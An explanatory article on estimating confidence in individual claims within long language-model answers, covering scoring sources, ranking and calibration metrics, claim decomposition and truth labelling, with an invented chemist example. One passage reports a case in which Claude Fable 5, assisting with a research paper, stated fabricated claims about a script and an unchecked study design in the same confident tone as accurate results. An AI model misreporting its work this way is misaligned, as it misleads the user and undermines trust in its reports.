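# Estimating confidence in individual claims within long answers from language models

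## What a per-claim confidence score is

A per-claim confidence score is a number that estimates how likely one factual statement in a large language model's long answer is to be true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write answers of several paragraphs that mix true and false statements. The scores let a reader or another program treat some statements with more caution than others. Researchers treat the subject as part of uncertainty quantification, and they call the plausible but false statements that the scores should help identify hallucinations.

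The following invented example is used throughout. A user asks about a chemist named Mara Ellison, and the model replies: "Mara Ellison was a Canadian chemist. She was born in 1931 in Halifax and won the Harrow Medal in 1978." This reply contains several claims. A claim, or atomic claim, is a short statement from an answer that someone could judge true or false on its own. A language model usually splits the answer into claims. Four of the claims appear below, each with its truth and an invented score. A fifth, her nationality, is left out to keep the arithmetic short.

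| Claim | Truth | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Ellison was a chemist | true | 0.95 |
| Mara Ellison was born in 1931 | false | 0.60 |
| Mara Ellison was born in Halifax | true | 0.80 |
| Mara Ellison won the Harrow Medal in 1978 | true | 0.55 |

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) formalizes this set-up. An answer is a set of claims $\{c_1, \dots, c_N\}$. Each claim $c_i$ has a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which comes from the model, and a label $z_i$, which comes from outside knowledge and is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. For the birth year, $p$ is 0.60 and $z$ is 0.

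### Why one score per answer is not enough

The four scores average 0.725, which is close to the fraction of claims that are true (three of four, or 0.75). But someone who wants to copy down the year of birth can't tell from the average whether that year is correct.

A single confidence score for a whole answer is less useful when the answer is longer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and short factual texts, with about 25 claims in a typical answer. In the biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct when checked against Wikipedia, but only 46% of sentences were, because a sentence often contains several claims and one false claim can make the whole sentence incorrect. If 72% of claims are correct, an answer with 25 claims contains about seven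 errors. A score of 0.72 for the whole answer would be accurate, but it wouldn't show the reader which seven claims were wrong.

A yes-or-no label for the whole answer works no better. If 95% of claims are true and errors are independent, an answer with 25 claims has only a 28% chance of being free of error, so "contains an error" is the right label for most such answers, including very good ones. These labels are useful for comparing models, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination rate based on whether a response contains any error, measured on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also measures whether the model repeats the particular error the user flagged, which is closer to judging a single claim.

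Whole-answer scores also carry some information. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments on biographies, scores from the best whole-answer method had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.67 with the share of correct content, depending on the model. These scores could help identify the weaker biographies, but not the incorrect claims within them.

Readers also can't detect errors from the prose itself. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes long answers that are coherent but factually wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, helping with a research paper, produced accurate tables of results and three unsupported claims in the same session. The model misdescribed what one script did, stated that the paper lacked a type of test question, and based an analysis of likely reviewer objections on a study design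 it had not checked. Its tone was the same throughout, and the paper's author found the fabrications only by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account. That case covers only one session, but *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) covers several models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a task where the text had to stick to supplied data. It reports that all of them made a noticeable share of unsupported claims and some outright contradictions.

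### Where a score can come from

The even tone has a simple mechanical cause. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number $l_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

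If a year is one token, a model that has just written "She was born in" might give a probability of 0.45 to "1931", 0.25 to "1929" and 0.15 to "Halifax", with the rest spread over other tokens. If the model then samples "1931", the reader sees only that year, just as they would if its probability had been 0.99. The 0.45 is also a poor estimate of the chance that Ellison was born in 1931, because it is the probability that "1931" is the next token. Some of the remaining probability went to "Halifax", which would continue the sentence differently but doesn't contradict a 1931 birth.

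A score can come from any of four sources. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 19 methods it tests into the same four categories.

- Token probabilities are the numbers just described, taken at the tokens that express the claim. They are available only if the model's provider returns them along with the text, or if the user runs the model.
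- Resampling means asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the claim recurs. It needs only text, though each further answer costs money and time.
- Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states itself, as a number or in words. It also needs only text, and a prompt that asks for it.
- Hidden states are the internal numbers that a model computes while it processes text, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to predict from them whether a claim is false. This requires access to the inside of the model, which in practice usually means running it on one's own hardware.

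Resampling and verbalized confidence are black-box methods because they need only the model's text. White-box methods need token probabilities or internal states. For large commercial models, the choice between them often depends on what the provider makes available. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Google returns probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, that OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and that Anthropic has never returned any. Availability also varies by model version. Microsoft's documentation lists token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models of the o3 and o4-mini period, while *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes GPT-5.1 as an exception in its series. On Google's forum, the user who opened *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* got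 probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from the two newer models. One reason for withholding probabilities is that they would help a competitor train a copy of the model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide both token probabilities and internal states.

Resampling needs a way to decide whether a claim recurs, because a second answer will seldom use the same words. The usual tool is an entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and gives the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Suppose a second answer reads "Ellison, a chemist born in Halifax in 1929, taught for thirty years." This implies the claim that she was born in Halifax and contradicts the claim that she was born in 1931. It is neutral towards the claim about the medal, because omitting a fact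 does not deny it.

### Ranking

A good set of scores puts true claims above false ones. This property is ranking, and it ignores the absolute size of the scores. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_i > p_j \mid z_i = 1,\ z_j = 0)$$

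Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Ellison reply has three true claims and one false one, so there are three pairs to compare. The chemist claim (0.95) and the Halifax claim (0.80) both score higher than the false birth year (0.60), but the medal claim (0.55) does not. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 2/3. The best claim-level method of Bouchard and colleagues reached a similar AUROC, 0.67, for Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts on science and geography. Their highest figure in any setting was 0.80.

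The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is based on the same ordering, with claims admitted one at a time from the highest score down. At each step, precision is the share of admitted claims that are true, and recall is the share of all true claims admitted so far. In the example, precision stays at 1 through the chemist and Halifax claims, drops to 2/3 with the birth year, and rises to 3/4 with the medal. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the three steps that admit a true claim, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92.

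That looks far better than 2/3, but the claims are ranked in the same order. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the share of true claims, but their AUPRC would be about 0.75 in a large collection where three in four claims are true. AUPRC also depends on whether the goal is to find true claims or false ones. If the goal is to find false claims, they are ranked from the lowest score up, which puts the true medal claim ahead of the false birth year and gives an area of only 0.5. An AUPRC therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of true claims and the kind of claim the test was meant to find.

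### Calibration

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true, so about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 should be true. Calibration matters whenever someone reads a score as a probability, and raw scores often can't be read that way. For example, a resampling score of 0.8 may mean that eight out of ten new answers supported the claim, while a verbalized score of 0.8 is a number that the model wrote down.

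The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts claims into groups with similar scores, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true}_b - \text{mean score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of claims. Splitting the Ellison claims at a score of 0.75 gives two groups of two. The upper group has an average score of 0.875 and both claims are true, so the gap is 0.125. The lower group has an average score of 0.575 and one claim is true, so the gap is 0.075. The ECE is 0.10. It would be 0.025 with all four claims in one group and 0.325 with each claim in its own group. The ECE therefore depends on the grouping, and four claims are too few for it to be more than an illustration.

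The Brier score avoids groups. It is the average squared difference between score and label:

$$\frac{(0.95-1)^2 + (0.60-0)^2 + (0.80-1)^2 + (0.55-1)^2}{4} \approx 0.151$$

A lower Brier score is better. The false birth year alone contributes 0.36 of the 0.605 in the numerator. The score is a convenient summary because it reflects both ranking and calibration, but this also makes it hard to tell which of the two is responsible for a bad score.

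Two other invented scorers for the same four claims show how much a scorer's ranking quality can differ from its calibration. The scores are in the same order as in the first table, and the ECE again uses two bins split at 0.75.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.151 |
| 0.09, 0.02, 0.08, 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.685 | 0.635 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |

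The scorer with tiny numbers ranks the claims perfectly, but anyone who read its numbers as probabilities would reject every claim in the reply. The constant scorer is perfectly calibrated on this reply, but because it gives every claim the same score, its scores can't be used to separate correct claims from incorrect ones.

One of the scorers that Bouchard and colleagues tested comes close to the tiny-number case. It links each claim to the resampled answers that imply it and rates the claim by PageRank, a measure of how central it is in that network. PageRank had the best AUROC on Gemini 2.5 Pro's science and geography texts, yet its ECE stayed above 0.6 in every setting. This is probably because PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole network, so in a network of dozens of claims each gets a few hundredths at most, although roughly 70% of the claims are true. Such low values do no harm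 when the scores are used to delete the weakest claims from an answer, but it would be absurd to print "2% likely" beside a claim.

### Confidence and truth

A scorer that does well on average can still miss false claims that the model makes without any sign of doubt, because all four sources draw on the model. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls false answers given with high confidence "delusions", and finds them in models of different sizes and under different ways of measuring uncertainty. Asking the models to reflect on their answers did little to remove the delusions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if every training text were correct.

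Some of these confident errors concern facts that the model can state correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an early 2025 paper, reported the pattern, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured it on small models from 2023 and 2024. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently, then put the same questions inside slightly different, natural-sounding prompts and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and the variety of meanings among resampled answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These percentages cover only short-answer errors on facts the model knew, so they don't estimate how often a claim in a long answer is confidently false. The models also gave many correct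 answers with low certainty, similar to the Ellison medal example at 0.55.

Now suppose that the model had firmly learned the wrong birth year. It would assign the token "1931" a high probability, repeat it in resampled answers, and rate the claim highly if asked. If the score were 0.97 instead of 0.60, the false claim would rank above all three true ones, the AUROC would fall from 2/3 to 0, and the Brier score would nearly double, to about 0.296. Drawing more samples would not help, since they would contain the same date, but checking a biographical dictionary might.

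## Splitting an answer into claims

Researchers call splitting an answer into claims "decomposition". The language model that does it usually works from a prompt with a few worked examples, and need not be the model that wrote the answer. Changing the prompt can change the number of claims, the share that are true and which ones look doubtful, even if the answer and the scoring method stay the same.

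### From sentences to claims

Most systems go through the following steps, though the order varies.

1. Software segments the answer into sentences. The Ellison reply has two.
2. A language model extracts the claims from each sentence. The second sentence, "She was born in 1931 in Halifax and won the Harrow Medal in 1978", gives three.
3. The model replaces pronouns and other references, so that "She was born in 1931" becomes "Mara Ellison was born in 1931". This is decontextualization: the claim no longer needs the surrounding text.
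4. The model drops whatever nobody could check. If the reply had also called Ellison the finest chemist of her generation, that opinion would go.
5. For scoring methods that use token probabilities or hidden states, a program maps each claim back to the tokens that express it.

For *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had people filter the sentences in 500 Chinese answers to open-ended questions and then extract claims from the factual ones. Of the 2,907 sentences, 2,484 stated facts, 258 were opinions and 64 were instructions. The factual sentences yielded 4,956 claims, about two per sentence and ten per answer. Filtering by sentence is coarse because a sentence like "The brilliant Ellison won the Harrow Medal" mixes an opinion with a fact. Bouchard and colleagues instead extracted the claims first and then removed only the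 subjective ones.

Extraction can also change what an answer asserts. Suppose a reply says that Ellison's rivals accused her of copying their results. A decomposer that returns "Ellison copied her rivals' results" asserts what the reply only reported as an accusation. *CREDENCE* (2026) constrains its decomposer to keep entities and reporting verbs for a similar reason. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) add a step before splitting. Their model finds the checkable part of a sentence and rewrites it using the user's question and two sentences on either side. It then lists the relations that the claims must preserve, such as attribution, cause, time and negation, before it splits the sentence. If the context doesn't settle what a reference means, the model returns a notice that the reference is unclear instead of guessing.

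Claims are hard to map back to tokens because the decomposer has rewritten the text. One approach is to have a language model list the words in the original sentence that express the claim, then look up the tokens for those words. This works for "Mara Ellison won the Harrow Medal in 1978", which shares most of its words with the reply. It can fail for "Ellison received an award in the late 1970s", or for a claim that the sentence only implies. A claim without matching tokens gets no score from methods such as claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which uses token probabilities but ignores uncertainty about wording. Tests of such methods should report how many claims went unmatched, because leaving them out removes the most heavily reworded claims.

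### Choosing the size of the unit

A claim is only one of the units a system could score. The table shows four options for the second sentence of the Ellison reply.

| Unit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | the whole second sentence | one error makes the entire unit false |
| Multi-fact unit | Ellison was born in 1931 in Halifax | a low score doesn't identify the doubtful fact |
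| Atomic claim | Ellison was born in 1931 | may lose context that a checker needs |
| Named-entity span | "1931" | misses errors in the words between names |

The size of the unit affects the score directly. Suppose the reply went on: "She married a Danish botanist named Holm." Three words carry the facts, and the model gave "Danish" a probability of 0.9, "botanist" 0.8 and "Holm" 0.7. A simple scorer multiplies the probabilities of a claim's key words. If the sentence counts as one claim, its score is

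$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$$

If the decomposer splits the sentence into three claims, about the husband's nationality, profession and name, their scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A system that flags every score below 0.6 would flag none of these claims, but it would flag the whole sentence if the sentence were scored as a single claim, even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

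Averaging makes the score depend less on length, but it can hide a low-probability word among high-probability ones. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.73, which passes the threshold, although the third word alone would not. Resampling has a similar problem. If eight of ten new answers give Halifax as Ellison's birthplace, six give 1931 as the birth year and five give both, the separate claims score 0.8 and 0.6, while the combined claim scores 0.5.

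Named-entity spans avoid the mapping problem because each span is already a string of tokens in the answer. But if Ellison was only nominated for the medal, the wrong word is "won", which is outside the spans "Harrow Medal" and "1978". Multi-fact units work better than atomic claims for methods that turn a claim into a question and compare the answers, because a question built from an atomic claim such as "Ellison was a chemist" may have several correct answers.

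### Sentences compared with claims

Bouchard and colleagues tested sentence-level and claim-level scoring on the same answers. The best sentence-level AUROC in any setting was 0.716, for Llama 4's biographies, and the best claim-level AUROC was 0.80, for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. These figures come from different models, so the table gives the best resampling scorer at each level for every model.

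| Model | Biographies: sentences | Biographies: claims | Science and geography: sentences | Science and geography: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.678 | 0.800 | 0.596 | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.573 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.695 | 0.783 | 0.670 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4o | 0.652 | 0.727 | 0.633 | 0.704 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.626 | 0.672 |

Claims score better than sentences in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.12. This is probably mainly because one false claim makes a whole sentence false, so a sentence's score has to reflect one wrong detail among several correct ones. Sentences also lose support when a resampled answer omits a detail. For example, an answer that confirms Ellison's birth details but leaves out the medal doesn't imply the whole second sentence of the reply, even though it doesn't contradict it.

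The two tests are not fully comparable, because the claim-level test dropped subjective claims while the sentence-level test kept every sentence. The labels also differ in quality. When GPT-4o regraded a sample that Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled, the two graders agreed more often on claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.84) than on sentences (0.63 to 0.70). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the gap in AUROC may therefore come from cleaner claim labels.

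Sentence-level warnings are still less wasteful than they would be if errors fell independently. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct and 46% of sentences were free of error. Answers in the study as a whole had about five claims per sentence, and at 72% accuracy, independent errors would leave only about 19% of five-claim sentences free of error. False claims seem to cluster in the same sentences, although a grader who reads a whole sentence may also overlook a small mistake.

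### How much decomposers disagree

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several decomposition methods on the same biographies of 500 people, which 12 language models had written. They then computed FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), the percentage of a text's claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The score changed with the decomposition method.

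The number of claims varied widely by method. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites averages from Wanner and colleagues' study of 20.2 claims per biography with one earlier prompt and 32.9 with another. Wanner and colleagues' own method produced an average of 43.5. It follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which the smallest facts are either properties of one thing or relations between things.

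Wanner and colleagues checked whether the extra claims were genuine by counting only those that the original sentence supported, which left 42.3 of the 43.5. A method that built claims from a grammatical parse did much worse. Only 86% of its claims were supported by the source sentence, and one of them read "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Removing unsupported claims raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 comparisons, which suggests that the decomposer's errors had been lowering the writing models' scores. Wanner and colleagues recommend this filter for any decomposer. It needs no outside evidence because it compares each claim only with its source sentence.

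The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instructions. Two prompts with the same examples but different instructions each produced about 32 supported claims per biography, and they split one sentence about the mathematician John Nash identically. Both also tended to produce series of claims in which each repeats the last and adds a detail. For the Ellison marriage, this would give "Ellison married a botanist", "Ellison married a Danish botanist" and "Ellison married a Danish botanist named Holm". With the probabilities above, their scores are 0.8, 0.72 and 0.504. Only the last falls below 0.6, so a reader might attribute the low score to the name alone, although "Danish" and "botanist" also lowered it.

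More recent decomposers are faithful to the text, at least on a small sample. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. One misrepresented the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model left out three claims. Faithful decomposers can still divide the same answer into different claims. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 350 of their hand-split answers, but its claims matched the human ones word for word with an F1 of only 41%. (F1 combines the share of the model's claims that match human ones with the share of human claims that the model found.) A looser measure of similarity gave 66%.

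### Repeated and trivial claims

A decomposer can change the apparent accuracy of an answer by adding claims that repeat others or state the obvious. In the table below, the first row is the original Ellison example. The second row adds "Ellison was born in 1931 in Halifax", with a score of 0.48 (0.60 × 0.80). The third instead adds four trivial truths, such as "Mara Ellison was a person" and "1931 is a year", each with a score of 0.99.

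| Claims | Share true | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original four | 75% | 0.67 |
| With one overlapping claim | 60% | 0.83 |
| With four trivial claims | 87.5% | 0.86 |

Neither addition gives the reader new information, and the medal claim still ranks below the false birth year. But the AUROC rises in both cases because the added claims are easy to rank, so AUROCs are hard to compare between studies that used different decomposers.

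Fine-grained but trivial claims easily inflate measured precision, according to *Core* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024), as cited in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025). The problem also occurs when nobody is trying to game a test. Magomere and colleagues had three annotators rate the claims that four decomposers extracted from 25 responses. The original FActScore prompt covered the content well, but its claims overlapped so much that they scored close to zero for uniqueness, and some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

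Counting supported claims does not catch this, as Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out: a decomposer could get a high count by paraphrasing one true claim many times. Huang measures three properties instead. Completeness is the probability that the claims together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the text implies. The third is an entropy that falls when claims overlap:

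$$-\sum_C P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

Here $C$ is a group of overlapping claims and $P(C)$ is the share of all claims in that group. Four distinct claims give a value of 1.39 with natural logarithms. If two of the four have the same meaning, the value falls to 1.04.

### Too little context and too much

Splitting can remove the information that identifies what a claim is about. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once the claim is separated from the text, a page about another Ann Jansson can appear to confirm it. The claim then gets the wrong label, which introduces an error into any test of a confidence score that uses that label.

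Adding context to a claim creates the opposite problem, because the added details may be wrong. "Mara Ellison, the chemist born in 1931, won the Harrow Medal in 1978" is easier to look up than the bare claim, but the birth year is wrong, which makes the whole sentence false. A reader who saw it flagged might doubt that she won the medal, even though that part is correct.

Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular facts" as a compromise. A rewritten claim should mean on its own what the original meant in context (decontextuality), and it should add as little as possible (minimality). Among rewrites that meet the first requirement, they define the best as the one that the most documents would fully support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version with her date of birth and her club, because fewer documents mention those.

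Their first experiment measured how often adding context to a claim brings in a second fact. They rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT answers using two existing prompts. When a rewrite contained more than one fact, they had a model write evidence supporting everything in the answer except one of the added facts, then checked whether the verdict on the rewritten claim changed. It changed for 3.9% of claims with the more cautious prompt and 13.4% with the looser one. After removing cases in which the addition was necessary, they estimated that the problem was real for 1.7% and 9.6% of claims. The higher rate would mean two or three affected claims in an answer with 25.

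The second experiment used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic claims, 73.4% with the cautious prompt, 74.7% for molecular facts and 76.2% with the looser prompt. The looser prompt was the most accurate, but Gunjal and Durrett judged that 56% of its rewrites contained more than they needed, against 24% for molecular facts. They read only 25 claims for that comparison, so the percentages are rough. The cautious prompt never added too much, but it left 76% of the claims ambiguous.

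Molecular facts therefore look like a reasonable default where names are ambiguous. For an answer about a person with an unusual name, replacing the pronouns with the name may be enough.

### Learned decomposers

In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, researchers train decomposers instead of writing prompts for them, usually to help the checker, the model that decides whether evidence supports each claim. Splitting does not always help the checker. According to Lu and colleagues, *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found that weaker checkers benefit more than stronger ones, because splitting gives them simpler claims.

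Huang's results fit that pattern. The strongest of seven checkers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) of 74.7% on unsplit claims. This fell to 73.3% when GPT-4 split the claims and to 72.4% when Huang's own small decomposer did. Three of the other checkers gained about a point from GPT-4's splitting. The test accepted the original claim only if every part passed. Under this rule, a checker that correctly accepts 95% of true parts would accept a true five-part claim only 77% of the time if its errors were independent. A system that shows a separate score for each claim does not combine verdicts this way, so these losses are only weak evidence against splitting in such a system.

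Lu and colleagues found that the best claim size depends on the checker. They built claims containing one, two, four or more facts and measured the checker's confidence, which they defined as the absolute difference between its probabilities for "true" and "false". With retrieved documents, Llama 3 8B was most confident on single facts, while a version of the older T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims with four. They then trained a small network to decide whether to keep splitting, and rewarded it when the checker's confidence rose.

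On claims from the search service Perplexity, this raised accuracy by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results on ChatGPT's claims were less encouraging, and they show that training a decomposer to make a checker more confident can also make the checker less accurate. When claims contained four facts and the checker's prompt included worked examples, confidence rose from 0.744 with the best fixed method to 0.824, but accuracy fell from 0.835 to 0.750.

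Magomere and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 13,700 examples from a much larger model. They then applied reinforcement learning with a broader reward for correct formatting, accurate verdicts from the checker, and claims that met a quality checklist. The table gives averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported text. VeriScore is a 2024 prompt that extracts only verifiable claims.

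| Decomposer | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, 8B model | 22.92 | 65.51% |
| Lu and colleagues' trained splitter | 1.66 | 65.91% |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, untrained 8B model | 7.75 | 69.17% |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B model | 8.33 | 69.76% |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, 405B model | 8.71 | 71.07% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained 8B model | 8.14 | 71.75% |

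Splitting too finely and splitting too little both work badly. On single sentences from Perplexity, the FActScore prompt produced 10.8 claims, while the trained model produced 2.4. The splitter of Lu and colleagues rarely split anything, and with it the checker correctly classified 94% of the supported long answers from Microsoft's Copilot but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The four decomposers that average about eight claims perform similarly, and on one set of general-knowledge answers, the same prompt without training did slightly better than the trained model. Training with rewards only for formatting and the checker's verdicts produced coarser claims and lowered macro-F1 on that set from 68.6% to 64.9%.

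All these tests measure verdicts on whole sentences or responses. They do not show which decomposer gives the best confidence scores for individual claims, so anyone building a scorer has to test that directly.

### Testing a decomposer on one's own answers

To test the effect of splitting, researchers can decompose the same answers twice and compare the scores. The resampled texts, token probabilities and source of the truth labels should stay fixed, so that any change comes from the splitting. Running one prompt twice shows how much its output varies by chance. Running a second prompt with different worked examples then shows how much the scores depend on the choice of decomposer.

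For each run, the tester removes any claim that its source sentence doesn't support. The tester then records the number of claims per answer, the share that are true, the share without matching tokens, the AUROC and the calibration error. Repeating the calculation without duplicate and trivial claims shows whether they account for a good result.

Claims from two runs may not match one to one, so the tester compares the runs word by word. The tester gives each factual word in the answer the lowest score of any claim that maps to it, then counts the words that fall below the warning threshold in one run but not the other. In the Ellison reply, the first run puts "1931" and "Halifax" in separate claims, which score 0.60 and 0.80. If the second run joins them into one claim that scores 0.48, a threshold of 0.5 flags both words in the second run and neither in the first. When many words switch,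 a threshold chosen with one decomposer needs to be set again before it is used with the other.

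## Getting truth labels and testing a scorer

To compute an AUROC or a calibration error, a tester needs to know whether each claim is true. The Ellison labels come with the example, but for real answers a person or a program has to supply them. Wrong labels can make a scorer look better or worse than it is.

### Human labels and FActScore

People can check claims by hand. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CCP, two annotators compared 100 English claims by Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, with Wikipedia. A claim counted as true only if both annotators found it supported. The four models in the paper's English tests wrote more than 12,700 claims in total, far too many to check by hand, and each new model produces more claims to label.

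For the larger set they used FActScore, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the passages support it. This study used ChatGPT as that model, and Bouchard and colleagues followed the same procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Being supported by Wikipedia is not quite the same as being true. If Wikipedia doesn't mention Mara Ellison's medal, FActScore labels the claim about it false even though the claim is true.

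FActScore agreed with the human labels on 77.2% of claims, with an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way because there were only 100 claims. Labelling every claim true would have given 70.1% agreement, since the annotators accepted that share of the claims. The study also reports an AUROC of 0.72 for FActScore against the human labels. Together with the agreement rate, this implies that FActScore accepted about 85% of the true claims and caught about 59% of the false ones.

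The study lists five of FActScore's mistakes. The last column gives CCP's score, converted from uncertainty to confidence.

| Claim | Human label | FActScore label | CCP confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg was director of the Max Planck Institute | true | false | 0.00 |
| Ray Charles used elements of Latin music | true | false | 0.28 |
| Sagan was a prolific writer | false | true | 1.00 |
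| Van Gogh was a pastor | false | true | 0.86 |
| Hawking showed early aptitude for science | false | true | 0.82 |

Fadeeva and colleagues suggest three causes: the checking model misjudges the claim despite having the evidence, the retrieved excerpt leaves out the relevant fact, or the article spreads the fact over several sentences. Human labels have problems too. Carl Sagan wrote many books, so the human label for that claim looks wrong, or at least very strict.

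### A model with web search

A language model with web search can check claims against sources beyond Wikipedia. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to find the names, dates, citations and other entities in an answer, search for evidence, and label each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but poorly documented detail is treated the same as an invented one.

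They checked the labels in two ways. First, a human independently labelled 50 spans and agreed with the model on 84% of them. For the second check, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors. The model found 729 (80.6%) of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

A false-flag rate of 15.8% can make a much larger share of the "false" labels wrong, because most entities in a typical answer are true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are false. At these rates, the model flags 161 of the false entities and 126 of the true ones, so 44% of its "false" labels are wrong, compared with about 5% of its "supported" labels.

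### What random mistakes do to AUROC

Let $a$ be the share of claims labelled true that are really false, and $b$ the share of claims labelled false that are really true. Let $A$ be the AUROC that perfect labels would give. Assume that the mistakes have nothing to do with the scores. The test compares a claim labelled true with a claim labelled false, and there are four possibilities:

| What the two claims really are | Probability | Chance that the claim labelled true scores higher |
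|---|---|---|
| both labels right | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| both claims false | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| both claims true | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| both labels wrong | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives

$$\text{observed AUROC} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a scorer with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.71, and a perfect scorer appears to have 0.85. The formula simplifies one that Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

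Random labeling mistakes don't change the ranking of scorers, on average, as long as $a + b$ is below 1, but they do shrink the differences between them. Two scorers at 0.80 and 0.75 would appear at 0.71 and 0.675. Because the gap is only 70% as wide, a test needs about twice as many claims to detect it. The best scorers' results drop the most because they are furthest from 0.5.

### When mistakes follow the scores

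Mistakes that correlate with the scores are worse, because they can change which scorer ranks best. The Ellison reply has an AUROC of 2/3, but one wrong label among its four claims can change that considerably. If the labeller can't find evidence of the medal and marks that claim false, the two claims still labelled true score 0.95 and 0.80 and those labelled false score 0.60 and 0.55, so the AUROC rises to 1. If the labeller instead marks "Mara Ellison was a chemist" false, the AUROC falls to 0.25.

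The medal case is more likely in practice. An obscure fact may be both rare in the model's training data, which lowers the model's confidence, and missing from the reference source, which produces a wrong label. The scorer's low score then counts as correct even though the claim is true.

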